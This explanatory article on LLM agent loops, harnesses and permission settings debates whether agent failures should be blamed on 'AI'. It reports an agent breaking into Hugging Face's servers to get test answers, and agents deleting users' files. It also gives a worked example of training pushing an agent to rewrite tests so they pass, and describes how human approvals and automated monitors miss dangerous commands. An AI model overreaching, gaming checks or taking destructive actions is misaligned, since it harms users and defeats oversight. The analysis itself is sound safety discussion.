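# Unsupervised AI agent loops, their failures, and why AI as a whole gets the blame

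## AI, language models and agent loops

An AI agent is usually a large language model inside an ordinary computer program. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and reports the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. Often the agent has access to files and the internet, and nobody checks each step. Such agents have deleted databases and personal files and broken into other companies' systems, and people often attribute these failures to "AI". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, argues that this particular design is at fault, not AI in general.

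### The field of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers all systems that perform tasks which seem to need intelligence, but these systems have little else in common. A route planner treats the road network as junctions with travel times between neighbours and searches for the quickest path, and it doesn't need to learn anything from data. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers that developers set by running it on examples and correcting its errors. Tesla's self-driving software also relies on neural networks, but it turns camera images into steering and braking many times a second, while chatbots such as ChatGPT return prose.

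Some systems combine several of these techniques. Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, used a language model to write messages to the other players while a separate planning program chose the moves. So a language model does not necessarily control the actions of a system that contains it.

### What a language model does

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, stored as a number. The network uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the network then picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

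Developers train an LLM in stages. First, they feed the network a very large collection of writing and computer code and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. (The standard method lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token.) At this stage the network can continue a text plausibly, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. To make it usable as an assistant, people or other models compare its answers, and developers train it further towards the preferred ones. Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a problem whose outcome a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of output that led to success more likely. For models meant to drive agents, developers apply reinforcement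 learning to whole sequences of actions as well as to single answers.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Newport explains that an LLM computes each token from everything already in its output, so the steps serve as temporary storage for a calculation that would not fit into one pass.

None of this training gives the model a means of acting. If an LLM outputs a command to delete a file, it has only produced text, and the file is not deleted. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the coding agent built around the company's Claude models, says that without tools, Claude "can only respond with text". Somebody who gets such a command from a chatbot has to copy it into a terminal, the window for typing commands to a computer, and press Enter before anything happens. They may do this without reading the command carefully.

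### The loop

A harness makes the copying unnecessary. It is the ordinary software around the LLM that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop or ask a person. A tool call is a request from the LLM for the harness to do something, such as edit a file or run a command. The request is text that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, in a format the harness can recognise and act on.

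Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, which contains general instructions from the developers, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The prompt ends with the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the LLM, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the LLM. The run ends when the LLM returns a message with no tool call.

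In outline, an agent loop is a very short program that asks an LLM for the next action, carries it out, reports the result to the LLM and repeats.

```
prompt = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    reply = LLM(prompt)                # text in, text out
    prompt = prompt + reply
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
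        if the settings (or the user) allow it:
            result = run(tool call)    # files and systems change here
        else:
            result = "refused"
        prompt = prompt + result
```

Only the line that runs the tool call interacts with anything outside the program, and what it can do depends on the tools. One common tool runs any command that the user could type into a terminal. That tool alone lets the loop install software, send data over the network or erase a disk. Developers can also give the model much narrower options. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, reported that OpenAI announced a service for companies at its developer conference in September 2026. In that service, the LLM selects from a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request, so the worst it can do is choose the wrong one.

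The harness and the computer limit what a tool call can do. Some of these limits are enforced by code, while others are only text that the LLM's output may not conform to. In Codex, the note about writable folders is text in the prompt. Codex also has a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the computer blocks forbidden actions. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

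A refused tool call does not end the run either. In the outline above, the refusal becomes more text at the end of the prompt. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a manual for developers who build on its harness, explains that the LLM receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

When the loop stops also depends on the LLM's output. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a loop that starts from a user's request stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. Developers can cap the number of round trips or the money spent, and Anthropic's developer manual recommends a budget for agents in regular service. Its harness sets neither limit by default. Having no limit suits a narrow task, but a request such as "improve this codebase" has no obvious end.

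### A worked example

Suppose a student keeps course notes in a folder of 64 one-page files and asks an agent to remove the duplicate pages. Anthropic counts each round trip between the LLM and the harness as a turn, and the final message as one more. OpenAI uses "turn" for everything from the request to the final message. By Anthropic's count, the run below takes five turns.

| Turn | What the LLM's output requests | What comes back from the harness | Effect on the disk |
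|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files in the folder | 64 file names, nine of which end in "copy" | None |
| 2 | Calculate a checksum for each file, a short code that is the same for identical files | 64 codes; six copies match their originals and three do not | None |
| 3 | Print the first ten lines of those three copies and of their originals | Six short extracts; the lines match in each pair | None |
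| 4 | Delete the nine files that end in "copy", then list the folder again | 55 file names | **Nine files disappear** |
| 5 | No tool call, only a message: nine duplicates removed, 55 pages left | Nothing; the loop ends | None |

Six of the deletions were correct, and two more were harmless because those copies differed from their originals only by a blank line at the end. The ninth file was the one the student had been revising from. Below the tenth line, it had a page of exam notes that existed nowhere else, and a file deleted by a typed command does not normally go to the recycle bin. The notes were never in the prompt because turn 3 printed only the first ten lines of each file. The command in turn 4 was a reasonable next step given the text the LLM received.

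Before turn 1, the student could have opened the folder, or told the agent to list the duplicates and wait. During turns 1 to 3, the harness may have shown each tool call and result, and someone who knew the notes might have paused at the ten-line comparison. Claude Code's guide describes two ways to step in during a run. The user can press a key that immediately stops the run and cancels the command in progress, or type a correction, which reaches the LLM as soon as the current tool calls finish.

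The most important chance to stop the deletion comes in turn 4, after the LLM has produced the delete command and before the harness runs it. A permission prompt, in which the harness asks the user to allow or refuse one tool call, would hold the command until the student answered. Whether a prompt appears depends on the approval settings. Without one, the harness runs the command almost immediately. If the student is at lunch, turns 1 to 4 form an unsupervised run, a stretch in which no person looks at the actions before they take effect. The deletion is then an unreviewed edit, a change that takes effect before anyone has examined it.

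After turn 5, the student can still read the closing message and inspect the folder, which can reveal the loss but is too late to prevent it. The message gives the correct count but wrongly calls one file a duplicate, and someone who reads only the message has no reason to suspect the mistake.

### Long runs and loops within loops

Four tool calls is a short run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four user prompts, each of which set off around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. The number rose with the user's knowledge of the subject, from about five actions per prompt for novices to twelve for experts. The company also used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them. People made about 70 percent of the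 planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The course-notes run fits that pattern, since the student decided to remove duplicates and the LLM's output determined what counted as a duplicate.

The prompt grows with each turn of a run, because an LLM keeps no record of earlier calls and the Codex harness therefore sends the entire history each time. If every turn adds k tokens, the prompt after n turns is about kn tokens long, and the harness has sent a total of k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens. A run of 100 turns that adds 2,000 tokens per turn ends with a prompt of 200,000 tokens and has sent about 10 million. Bolin acknowledges that the amount sent grows with the square of the number of turns. The amount of computation need not grow that fast, because each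 new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the servers can reuse their earlier work on it.

Every LLM has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Reusing work doesn't raise this limit. Hundreds of tool calls can fill the window, and one very large file can take up a good part of it. When the prompt nears the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary and carries on, a process called compaction.

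Anthropic warns developers that the summary made during compaction may leave out specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises them to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness adds to every request. If the student's first message had included "leave week 6 alone" and the job had covered thousands of pages, that instruction could have dropped out of the prompt halfway through. The loop would have continued without it, and the screen might not have shown that it was missing.

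The limit on prompt length is also the main reason one loop starts others. When a prompt grows long and cluttered, the LLM's results can get worse even before the window is full. In Newport's account, the harness can therefore hand one step of the task to a second loop, which starts with a fresh prompt containing only what that step needs and passes its result back to the first. The second loop may start a third. Developers call these secondary loops sub-agents, and the press has called large groups of them "swarms", though Newport describes them as a strategy for managing prompts.

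In Anthropic's harness, a sub-agent starts without the history of the loop that launched it and returns only its final response, as the result of a tool call. This keeps the main prompt short but leaves detail out of the main record. Suppose the student asks the agent to remove duplicates from the notes of forty courses, and the agent starts one sub-agent per course. The sub-agents make the deletions, and the main loop receives forty short reports such as "removed nine duplicates". Neither the LLM in that loop nor a person reading its history sees the ten-line comparison behind any of these reports.

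Loops can run side by side without such a hierarchy when a user starts several at once. One person cannot read the tool calls of five loops as closely as those of one. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people use Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, drawing on data from OpenAI, where several of them work. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two tasks running at the same time, while nearly 29 percent of users inside the company had five or more running together at some point.

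### How common agents are

Use of agent loops grew quickly during 2026, from a small base. At the start of June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put Codex at more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth were office and other knowledge workers, and most of the rest were software developers. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for multi-step office tasks, and within two weeks the two products together had passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September they had over 35 million, according to Sina's Chinese-language report on OpenAI's developer conference, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That was roughly 3 percent of the more than 1.2 billion weekly users ChatGPT had as a whole, so for most people "using AI" still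 meant typing to a chatbot.

Codex use varies widely between groups. Johnston and colleagues found in June that fewer than 1 percent of OpenAI's active users on personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3 percent on business accounts and nearly everyone at OpenAI. Chatbots and agents also overlap more than the product names suggest. About 22 percent of exchanges in ChatGPT involved at least one tool, such as a web search, while about 40 percent of exchanges in Codex involved none.

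The same study has the best figures on running time. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours in an average day. The measure adds up overlapping tasks, so this is equivalent to about three loops running around the clock. Customers outside OpenAI ran Codex for much less time, and the typical customer used it only occasionally. But the share of personal-account users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between January and June.

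Those measurements predate the summer's growth, and newer products encourage longer runs. Scribner reported that in September OpenAI introduced Dots, an always-on assistant that continues its projects in the background, and made it easier to run Codex on remote servers and check on it from a phone. The published statistics also cover the least supervised use poorly. Johnston and colleagues excluded tasks launched by batch scripts from their running times, and Anthropic restricted its 400,000 sessions to interactive ones, while noting that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity.

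## The argument that the loop is at fault and not AI as a whole

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that a system it was testing on hacking problems had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers. A common reaction was that AI had begun to ignore its makers. Cal Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, an essay from August 2026, instead blames the way companies build and run this kind of system. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

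1. The systems that failed are agent loops, in which a harness automatically carries out plans that an LLM wrote.
2. An LLM's output is plausible, in the sense that it could have appeared in the texts the model was trained on, and plausible output need not respect human norms.
3. Nobody checks that output during the run.
4. Other powerful AI systems, such as Tesla's driving software, AlphaFold and Cicero, show no such behaviour.
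5. So the fault lies in one design, and blaming "AI" misleads.

### How the premises fit together

The argument depends mostly on the claim that LLMs produce plausible text. They learn to guess missing words in real texts, Newport reasons, and "plausible is not the same as normative". A chatbot may invent a quotation because it looks just like a real one. A junior engineer asked to break into a test server would understand that the point is to assess the server's security, and would never steal the answers instead. But a plan to steal the answers is plausible text, and the training data may even have contained riddles in which the unexpected solution was the right one.

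Someone reading a chat can ignore a bad suggestion, but in an unsupervised run the harness acts on it and builds the next prompt on the result. Newport calls this "actuated telephone", after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. Over thousands of prompts, the original goal becomes garbled, and the harness acts on each version of it.

The objection is to long, unsupervised runs with powerful tools, not to every agent loop. In a July essay, *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport wrote that professional programmers supervise their coding harnesses closely because LLM plans often need correcting. Newport compares an unsupervised run to strapping a weedwhacker, a motorised garden trimmer, to a dog in the hope that it will clear the backyard. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged cars, nobody would say that the dog and trimmer had "gone rogue". The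 owner would have to admit that dogs are unpredictable and that it was foolish to attach something dangerous to one. In this comparison, the owner is at fault, the dog isn't malicious, and the accident is no reason to distrust garden tools in general.

The contrast with Tesla, AlphaFold and Cicero is weaker support because those systems differ from an agent loop in several ways. They do narrow jobs, they don't use an LLM as their main planner, and they can't run arbitrary commands on a computer. The contrast doesn't show which of these differences matters, so Newport needs the claim about plausibility to identify the LLM's plans as the problem.

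### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks current agents have a basic design fault, but a different one. In April 2026 he told an audience that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and called this "a very bad way to produce an action" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

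LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. A planner can apply the model repeatedly to predict the results of a sequence of actions before taking any of them, and can discard any sequence that would break a rule. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing such models so that agents can plan "subject to safety guardrails".

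In the course-notes example, such a planner would predict what the folder would contain after the delete command. If it had a rule against destroying text that exists nowhere else, it would reject the command, but only if it had read the ninth file to the end or its prediction allowed for the part it had not read.

Most of LeCun's evidence concerns the physical world. In the Decoder's account of his debate with Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, LeCun argued that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, whereas a video can continue in endless ways. That reasoning does not transfer easily to agent loops, where both the commands and their results are usually text. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that LeCun nevertheless included digital systems, and so agent loops, in a talk in Seoul in October, when he said that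 any system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. In the same talk, he granted that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics.

Newport and LeCun are describing different failures. The junior engineer can foresee what stealing the answers would achieve, but refrains because the employer doesn't want it. An agent that steals them is overreaching, which means it serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user allowed. LeCun's complaint better fits a scope mistake, in which an agent wrongly believes its action affects less than it does, as when it deletes the student's only copy of the exam notes. Accurate prediction would prevent many scope mistakes, but it would not by itself prevent overreach, because a system that foresaw every consequence could still steal the answers, and do so more efficiently.

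In the debate that The Decoder reported, LeCun proposed dealing with overreach through "objective-driven" systems, which have hard-coded goals and guardrails that rule out particular actions. Somebody would have to write guardrails that cover the right cases. Cal Newport's *Why Can't We Tame AI?*, from June 2025, illustrates how hard that is with Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which robots obey three built-in laws and nearly every plot depends on an odd case where the laws produce unsettling behaviour. Newport was writing about training chatbots, but the difficulty applies at least as much to hard-coded rules.

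LeCun and Newport both hold the companies responsible for the July break-in. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Newport sees the problem as a company's literal request, which can differ inside the loop from what the company means.

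Newport and LeCun make nearly opposite proposals. For cybersecurity, Newport would keep the LLM but remove the unsupervised loop, so that a person talks with a model trained on hacking and decides what to do with its suggestions. LeCun would keep machines that act on their own but would not use an LLM to plan their actions.

Neither proposal obviously replaces what agents do now. A commenter on Newport's follow-up essay objected that asking a person to approve every step does not scale, and that Tesla's software, AlphaFold and Cicero are not transforming programming. A commenter on his earlier essay pointed out that Alphabet owns DeepMind and Elon Musk controls both Tesla and an LLM company, so Alphabet and Musk could easily borrow a non-LLM planner if it worked better. Newport suspects that LLM companies neglect the alternatives because their business depends on LLMs. LeCun has a commercial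 interest too, as Brown University noted that LeCun's AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion. The company lists industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among its main applications, and does not mention programming or office work.

### Whether "plausible" still describes an agent's output

Newport's description of LLMs as guessers of missing words fits the first stage of their training. For agents, developers add reinforcement learning on whole tasks. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how developers train agents, gives the aim as a policy that maximises the expected total reward over a task. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and in an LLM agent the network itself plays that role. In symbols, training tries to raise

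J = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the length of the task and E is the average over many attempts. Often the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the result. *StraTA* (2026), which proposes a training method for long tasks, describes this kind of learning as "trial and error in an environment".

The two kinds of training can favour very different outputs. Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. Before reinforcement learning, it tries to repair the code in 99 of 100 attempts, which works one time in five. In the remaining attempt, it rewrites the test so that it cannot fail, which always works. Suppose each round of training makes the model copy its successful attempts in proportion to how often they occur, and repairs get no more reliable. The odds of rewriting the test then grow fivefold per round, so its share of attempts rises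 from 1 percent to about 5 percent after one round, 20 after two, 56 after three and 86 after four. Real training changes a model more gradually, repairs usually improve as well, and developers try to block such shortcuts, but the example shows how a check can make a rare output the normal one by rewarding it.

Newport's premise still holds in one respect: an agent's output need not respect human norms, because a reward for the result does not cover how the agent got there unless the developers build that into the check. But the word "plausible" needs revising, because it no longer explains which outputs to expect. If an agent merely produced plausible text, its errors should scatter, like the dog's route or the whispered message. Training on results should instead push the errors towards whatever the check rewards. A closer comparison would be a dog that gets a treat for every patch it clears,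 and so goes through the fence to clear the neighbour's flower beds.

Critics of Newport's account have made a similar point about the July break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributed the break-in to models "trained to achieve objectives" that go to ever greater lengths to achieve them. A reader of Newport's follow-up essay objected that the agents had pursued their technical goals "intelligently and persistently", which is hard to reconcile with a garbled message. Newport later added a note to that essay acknowledging that the model had reportedly been tuned towards cooperation, which made the messages between loops "somewhat expected". This explains the messages by the model's later training rather than by its guessing missing words.

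Newport discusses later training but calls it "much too crude" to instil a complicated sense of human norms. His supporting argument, summarised in the 2025 essay, is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the model. He concluded that humanlike behaviour is easier to program than humanlike ethics. *Beyond Pipelines* reports that this older method cannot efficiently train agents for long tasks, which is why developers turned to rewards for outcomes. The newer training is far from crude at teaching skills, but it can be cruder than human feedback at teaching norms, since a single pass or fail at the end of a long task gives very little information about whether the steps were acceptable. Newport's worry about norms is therefore better supported than his explanation for it.

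### Whether LLM agents can plan

According to The Decoder's summary, LeCun holds that LLMs cannot truly plan. Studies commonly found this a few years ago, but results from newer models have overturned it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight standard domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a validation program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-5 solved 205. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps.

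To see whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152, so some models depend on familiar names much more than others. The models' advantage over conventional programs also varied by domain. On planetary rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 of 45 and the best conventional program solved 34. The conventional programs used far less computing power throughout. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used an easier test and found that Gemini 3 Flash succeeded about 97 percent of the time by itself, while GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a formal planning framework.

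These tests provide less evidence about LeCun's other claim, that agents cannot predict what their actions will do. Each task came with a complete description of the available actions and their effects, so the model only had to find a sequence that worked under those rules. An agent working on an unfamiliar computer system is not given a full list of what a delete command, for example, will destroy.

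*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It describes a model trained to predict how computer environments respond, and examines the model's reasoning during terminal tasks. In one case, the trained model correctly predicted that changing a mail server's routing table would not be enough, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults the table, so the model changed the list of recipients instead. The version without this training got the order wrong and ran out of time. Among steps whose reasoning contained an explicit prediction, accuracy rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

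LLM agents can predict consequences, and training improves their predictions, but this one still got more than one in five wrong. Many such errors do little harm in a loop, because the harness returns the real result and the next step can adjust. After an irreversible action, that result comes too late. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also links prediction to destructive commands. According to that survey, whether LLMs contain world models is still contested.

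Part of the dispute is about words. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several different things. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition very close to LeCun's, and proves that an agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, whatever its architecture. The proof presents the agent with choices between two incompatible goals. Each choice shows which goal the agent's policy treats as more achievable, and enough choices determine the probabilities behind them.

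Suppose that the agent's chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, for all goals with up to n sub-goals. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for an outcome with an even chance (P = 0.5) is at most about 0.11. For an outcome that happens one time in a hundred, the error can reach 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent could be highly competent and still have learned nothing about that outcome. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not require agents to learn rare transitions. This matters for deletions because a clean-up command that is harmless 99 times may destroy the only copy of something on the hundredth.

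The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, and that the environment is finite and has fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem also applies only to agents as competent as it assumes, and whether a given LLM agent is that competent on a given computer is an open question.

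Some evidence supports LeCun. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that simulate the outcomes of their actions in a virtual household. Much of the benefit came from restating information the agent already had, and notes recalling the history could provide part of it with less computation. According to the paper, an agent that relies on optimistic simulations may also take an action when the conditions for it are not met. An ordinary harness does not check for this, because it runs any permitted tool call, even if the model made a bad prediction or none at all. LeCun is wrong that LLMs cannot plan, but he is right that the usual loop does not require a reliable forecast before it acts.

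### What the word "AI" should cover

Newport argues that agent loops are "not synonymous with AI". This is true in the narrow sense, since the field also includes route planners and protein predictors. In the follow-up essay, Newport adds that LLM companies like to conflate their tools with AI in general because this makes the products seem almost supernatural.

Agents are still a small minority of AI products by number of users, since far more people use ChatGPT than OpenAI's agent products. This weakens the obvious objection to blaming only the loop, which is that people name a technology after the products they meet and the leading AI companies now promote agents. Most of the leading products may be agents if judged by advertising, but most people don't use them yet. A broader count would include chatbots that call tools, but a chatbot that searches the web cannot delete anybody's files.

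The objection applies more strongly to Newport's own use of "AI". Newport opens *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* by describing a survey of more than 300 software developers, most of whom had shifted from writing code to instructing agents, and calls AI coding tools "the prime example of the power of AI". A coding agent that counts as AI when it cuts a week's work to two days should also count as AI when it deletes a database. LeCun is no stricter with the term. He told the audience at Brown University that "AI sucks", then talked about systems that manipulate language.

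Other writers think the argument about terms misses what matters. Platformer complained that people who dismiss AI risks are "obsessed with the definitions of terms", and argued that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* held that attempts to play down the break-in as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue" miss the point. ("Misaligned" means a system pursues something other than what its developers intended.) Neither objection requires the whole field to be at fault, since a fault confined to one design can still be very serious if the largest companies are all building that design.

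Whether "AI" is a fair short name depends on the sentence. "An AI deleted the files" refers to one system and is accurate. "AI deletes files" is a claim about AI systems in general, most of which cannot delete anything. A hospital that hears "AI ignores instructions" might withdraw software that only marks suspicious areas on a scan, while an office that hears the same thing might not realise that the warning applies to the coding assistant it installed last month. Saying "AI agent" instead adds only one word and would let both know which system to check.

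## Why the edits go unreviewed

Newport's third premise is that nobody checks an LLM's output during a run. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Many edits still reached files unseen because users turned the questions off or answered them without reading, and because developers let some edits through on the assumption that somebody could undo them.

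### Settings that skip the question

Claude Code has several permission modes, which differ in how much they auto-approve, or allow without asking. The table shows the main ones, as Anthropic describes them in its documentation and engineering posts.

| Mode | What runs without a permission prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading and searching files |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file operations such as edits |
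| Auto | Reading, edits inside the project folder, and other actions that pass an automated check |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

In any mode, users can add rules that approve or block particular tools. Anthropic says that a blocking rule applies even when the user has bypassed approval prompts, and that an instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never delete anything", does not change what the harness allows.

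People often approve commands in advance because repeated prompts annoy them. Someone who has allowed the same harmless command ten times clicks "don't ask again" or writes an equivalent rule. A rule for one narrow job, such as formatting code, allows little else, but a rule for Python allows much more because Python runs whatever program it receives. Suppose the student with the course notes lets the agent run Python so that it can count pages. If the agent later writes a Python program that deletes files, the rule covers that too, and the student sees no prompt.

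Broad approval rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve terminal commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules approving Python or similar tools, which the company considers equivalent in practice. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off the checks.

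The professional programmers who Newport says supervise their harnesses closely may do so by reading the finished code, but about half of these users had already opted out of being asked about the commands that can do the most damage.

### Edits that developers exempt

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that reading and searching skip the check because they change nothing, and that edits to files inside the project folder skip it too. Most other actions, including terminal commands and changes outside the folder, go to a second model, which compares each one with the user's request and blocks it if it looks dangerous and unauthorised.

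The exemption for edits saves time, and Anthropic's engineers justify it by saying that such edits are "reviewable via version control". Version control software, usually Git, records each saved state of a set of files. After a run, a programmer can list every line that differs from the last saved state and undo any of the changes.

Many companies add a second barrier by letting an agent's changes enter the shared code only through a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can read before accepting it. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a self-driving company, leaves research agents running overnight and has people review their pull requests in the morning. Nobody reviews the edits as the agent makes them, but they remain drafts until somebody accepts the pull request.

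This protection has gaps even for programmers. Git can't recover work done since somebody last saved to it. It also normally keeps its records inside the project folder, where a bad command can destroy them along with the files, as reportedly happened in September when a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 files. People who keep essays, accounts or lecture notes in an ordinary folder usually have no version control. If an agent overwrites a page there, the old text survives only if the harness or a backup service kept a copy.

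In early November 2026, William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that the agent deleted a year of lecture notes and the syllabus for the course he was teaching. Baude was lucky that Claude left a message listing the deleted files. The message, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduced, added that Claude had found one wrong citation but had not edited the notes.

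Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) adds that Claude reported the deletions before Baude noticed them, and asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files for a limited time.

How the deletion got past the harness is not publicly known. Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that neither the Claude model nor the interface has been disclosed, and the published accounts do not give Baude's approval settings. Anthropic had scheduled auto mode to become the default in most Claude apps about a week earlier, but Baude may not have been using it. Even if auto mode was on, the exemption for edits may not explain the loss, because auto mode would normally send a terminal delete command to the automated check.

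The case shows why it matters to have a version history that the agent cannot reach. Dropbox kept earlier versions of Baude's files, as Git does for a programmer's code. If the files had been on an unsynchronised laptop, he could have lost a year of notes over the same lunch.

Recovery also depended on Baude knowing something was wrong. If the agent had kept every file but got one page number in thirty wrong, Baude would have had no obvious reason to look at the old versions. The mistake might have surfaced months later in a lecture. Programmers can run tests and read a list of changed lines, but a lecturer would have to check the numbers against the book. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges this difference, noting that verifying an agent's output may take significant effort in fields such as law, medicine and finance.

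### Approving without reading

Permission prompts should catch such mistakes before they happen, but people approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic's engineers reported an approval rate of 93 percent when they introduced auto mode, and the figure in the August announcement was 97 percent. The engineers call the problem approval fatigue, meaning that after many prompts people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reading 200 prompts a day carefully, at 20 seconds each, would take more than an hour, and most would be for safe commands.

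However, a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read those plans. But people may reject a plan because they want something else, so the gap between 3 and 39 percent does not measure attention either. Researchers would have to show people dangerous requests to find out whether they notice them.

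In a study published on 7 August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people approve dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

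The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
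| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added almost nothing to auto mode's check. Auto mode alone would have stopped 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands, and letting either auto mode or a tester stop a command would have raised that only to 89.6 percent. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

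The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers who clicked through 50 prompts may instead have been quicker and less careful from the start. Unless the command's position was random, the figures cannot separate these two explanations. Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation in any case, because people missed about five in six even early in a session.

### What the study cannot show

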